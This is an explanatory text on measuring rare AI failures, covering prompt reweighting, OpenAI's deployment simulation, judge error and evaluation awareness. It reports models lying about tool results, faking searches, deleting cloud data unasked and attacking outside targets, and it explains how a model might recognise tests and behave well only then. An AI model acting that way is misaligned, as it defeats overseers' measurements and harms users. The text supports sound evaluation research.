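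Test results can differ from deployment results because users send different prompts from those in the test, or because the test environment responds differently from the real one. The model may also detect the test and behave differently, or the judge may score its outputs wrongly.

### Reweighting the mix of prompts

An evaluator can correct a mismatch in prompts if the test includes every kind of prompt that users send. Let $T(x)$ be the share of test runs with prompts of kind $x$, and $D(x)$ the share in deployment. The evaluator weights each run by $D(x)/T(x)$, a likelihood ratio for prompts instead of actions.

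Suppose half of the test runs are coding tasks, which fail 2% of the time, and half are chat questions, which fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate in the test is 1.05%. If coding makes up only a tenth of real use, each coding run gets a weight of 0.2 and each chat run a weight of 1.8. The corrected rate is $0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.29\%$. The same weights correct the mean loss, CVaR and every other law-invariant measure. Weighting makes the estimates somewhat less precise, since 1,000 weighted runs have an effective sample size of about 610.

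The correction assumes that prompts of the same kind fail equally often in the test and in deployment. That may be false if the test's coding tasks are short and the users' are long. Even wording matters. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, rewriting prompts changed some failure probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

The support condition applies to prompts as well, so reweighting can't account for situations the test never sampled. Suppose 2% of real use is hour-long agent tasks, and the test contains none. The other 98% contributes about 0.28 percentage points to the failure rate. The agent tasks could add anywhere from 0 to 2 points, so the true rate could be between about 0.28% and 2.28%. Reweighting also doesn't help when test prompts barely overlap with real ones, as with RareTrap's constructed strings of tokens.

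Pinterest avoids the problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company logs what users see and takes a daily sample that favours posts that many people saw and that a separate model considers risky. The estimate corrects for this by dividing by each post's known chance of selection, and a small constant in the formula gives every post some chance of being selected. In three policy areas, adding the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into a sample of the same size. In a simulation with less accurate scores, the estimates remained almost unbiased, but the intervals around them widened by up to 63%.

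### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer about to release a new model has no logs of its use, but usually has logs from the previous model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for using them, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
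2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a judge model to check the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

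They compared the method with two baselines. The first, "Challenging Prompts", is an existing set of tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second, the previous-rate baseline, assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
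| Correct direction, all disallowed-content rates that could be compared | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous rate: 9 of 20 |

Extremist content accounts for part of the gap between 92% and 54%. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in this category, where neither model failed in testing and the predicted change was therefore zero. Without those three comparisons, the 92% becomes 9 of 10 and the 54% becomes 7 of 10.

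Deployment simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall. It gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test found no significant advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so developers can't limit the method to the cases where it works best. But the previous-rate baseline can never predict an increase. It seems reasonable to treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate, without trusting the exact figure.

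The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out business customers, third-party software that uses the models, coding agents, and conversations with attached files.

### How rare a behaviour the method can detect

OpenAI gives two detection limits for different tasks. One is a preregistered threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic after release. At that rate, the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain 20 cases on average. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour at this rate has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

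The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. But the threshold is valid only if ten appearances are enough, and there is little evidence that they are. The researchers know of only one new misbehaviour in the period, which appeared with GPT-5.1, and their audit detected it in a retrospective simulation. The threshold also depends on the sample size. By the same calculation, a pre-release simulation of 200,000 conversations would have a threshold of about 0.01%.

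The other limit is on measuring rare behaviours. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that in these experiments the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replayed messages contain one case on average, while a deployment with 3 billion messages a day would have 15,000 cases a day.

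### Old conversations from the public

Outside evaluators can try the same method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, surprisingly close for such old data.

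Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. They also report an average error of 3.6 across all the misbehaviour categories, most of which are those same six. The two figures cannot both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so a few very large errors may explain the 37-fold difference. In any case, about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and reweighting cannot turn them into long agent tasks.

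### A 21-fold miss and its cause

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

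Sampling error cannot explain why the forecast was too low. The forecast corresponds to roughly three cases in about 200,000 replayed conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The real rate was eight times the upper end of that interval.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and the prompts now matched deployment, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated replies in the simulation and the software in the real product. Any developer can run the same check before a release by replaying the current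 model on its own logs and checking whether the simulation reproduces the known rates.

Environments are harder to copy when an agent uses tools. If a test's payment service always responds at once, the test will never show an agent paying twice after a timeout. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so an environment that works too smoothly will probably make an agent look safer than it is. Giving an unreleased agent access to real systems would make the test more realistic, but it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

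They had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on coding tasks from OpenAI staff by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. At first, the judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

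This is good evidence that ordinary runs look realistic, but weak evidence about rare ones. If 99% of the simulated runs were indistinguishable from real ones and the other 1% were obvious fakes, the judge would also pick the simulated run 49.5% of the time. Those fakes could be the runs in which an agent tries something dangerous.

OpenAI has since used the method on a much more capable agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, was flagged 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was less convincing than before. The comparison of the two models is probably more reliable than either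 rate alone, because many flaws in the environment affect both.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests. Agent simulations seem to be easier to spot. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. But the original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect how often each model mentions tests.

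Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its test runs and never misbehaves in those. If recognition is unrelated to the opportunity for harm, a true failure rate of $p$ will appear as

$$(1-a)\,p .$$

The measured rate is about 10% too low at $a = 0.096$, which hardly matters, but 100 times too low at $a = 0.99$.

But a model may well be more likely to recognise a test when it has an opportunity to do harm, because an unguarded password, for example, looks like a trap. If only 1% of tasks offer a chance to do serious harm, a model that recognises the test in just those tasks, and therefore behaves well in them, will have an awareness rate of 1% and a measured rate of serious harm of zero. A low awareness rate is therefore reassuring only if it is also low in the tasks where the model could do serious harm.

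OpenAI also compared the two models after excluding every task in which either one's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This excludes only awareness that a model writes down, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that tests and real use appeared largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

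Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, in which case the test would overstate the real risk.

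### False alarms from the judge

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful output but also one in 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the true rate.

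| Runs | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Measured rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 11 | 9.0 to 13.3 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 10.8 to 11.2 |

More rollouts do not help, because false alarms grow in proportion to real failures. The interval shrinks around 11 and never includes the true value of 1.

If $r$ and $f$ are known, solving the formula for $p$ gives a correction:

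$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}.$$

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses this correction for answers written in the model's own words. The correction works well for common behaviours. If $m$ is 25%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, the corrected rate is 23.5%. If $f$ is really 6%, the corrected rate only falls to 22.6%.

For rare failures, the correction needs an extremely precise value of $f$. If people label a million harmless outputs to measure how often the judge wrongly flags them, they will find about 100 false alarms. The estimate of $f$ will then have a standard error of about 10% of its value, or 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. As the number of test runs grows without limit, the interval's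 width depends only on the human-labelled outputs.

Having people review the flagged outputs, as suggested earlier, avoids the need to estimate $f$. In the example with a million runs, they would read about 110 and confirm about 10. More rollouts now help, because they produce more confirmed failures. With 100 million runs, people could read a random tenth of the 11,000 flagged outputs and multiply the number they confirm by ten. They need to read carefully, because wrongly confirming 5% of the false alarms would make the estimate 50% too high.

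False alarms distort tail measures more than the mean. Suppose a judge grades harm from 0 to 10, and every output is harmless, but the judge gives one output in 1,000 a 10. The mean loss is only 0.01, but the CVaR at $\beta = 0.01$ is 1.

The judge's mistakes also limit what OpenAI's comparison can prove. Williams and colleagues used the same judge model for the forecasts and the measured rates. If it missed half of all cases in both, a forecast could match the measured rate even though both were half the true rate.

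### Failures that the judge misses

Suppose the judge catches only 80% of failures. If a million runs include ten failures, the judge misses two, which are left among nearly a million unflagged outputs. Someone who reads 1,000 of those outputs at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding a failure. If they find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged outputs are failures, and that limit is 300 times the true failure rate across all runs.

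If the judge gives scores, reviewers can concentrate on unflagged outputs that came close to the cutoff. They should also read some of the rest, chosen with known probabilities, so that they can weight the results as Pinterest does. They can also test the judge on failures that people have already confirmed and count how many it detects. A judge that detects crude lies may still miss subtle ones, so the result applies to real failures only if the examples resemble them.

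Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a severe case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The correction formula could not recover the true rate because a check that never flags anything has $r = f = 0$, which makes the formula 0/0.

The judge had often flagged the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125, yet all 220 passed. The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Running a few conversations with known defects through the whole system, instead of testing the judge alone, would have shown that the judge's output had no effect on the result.
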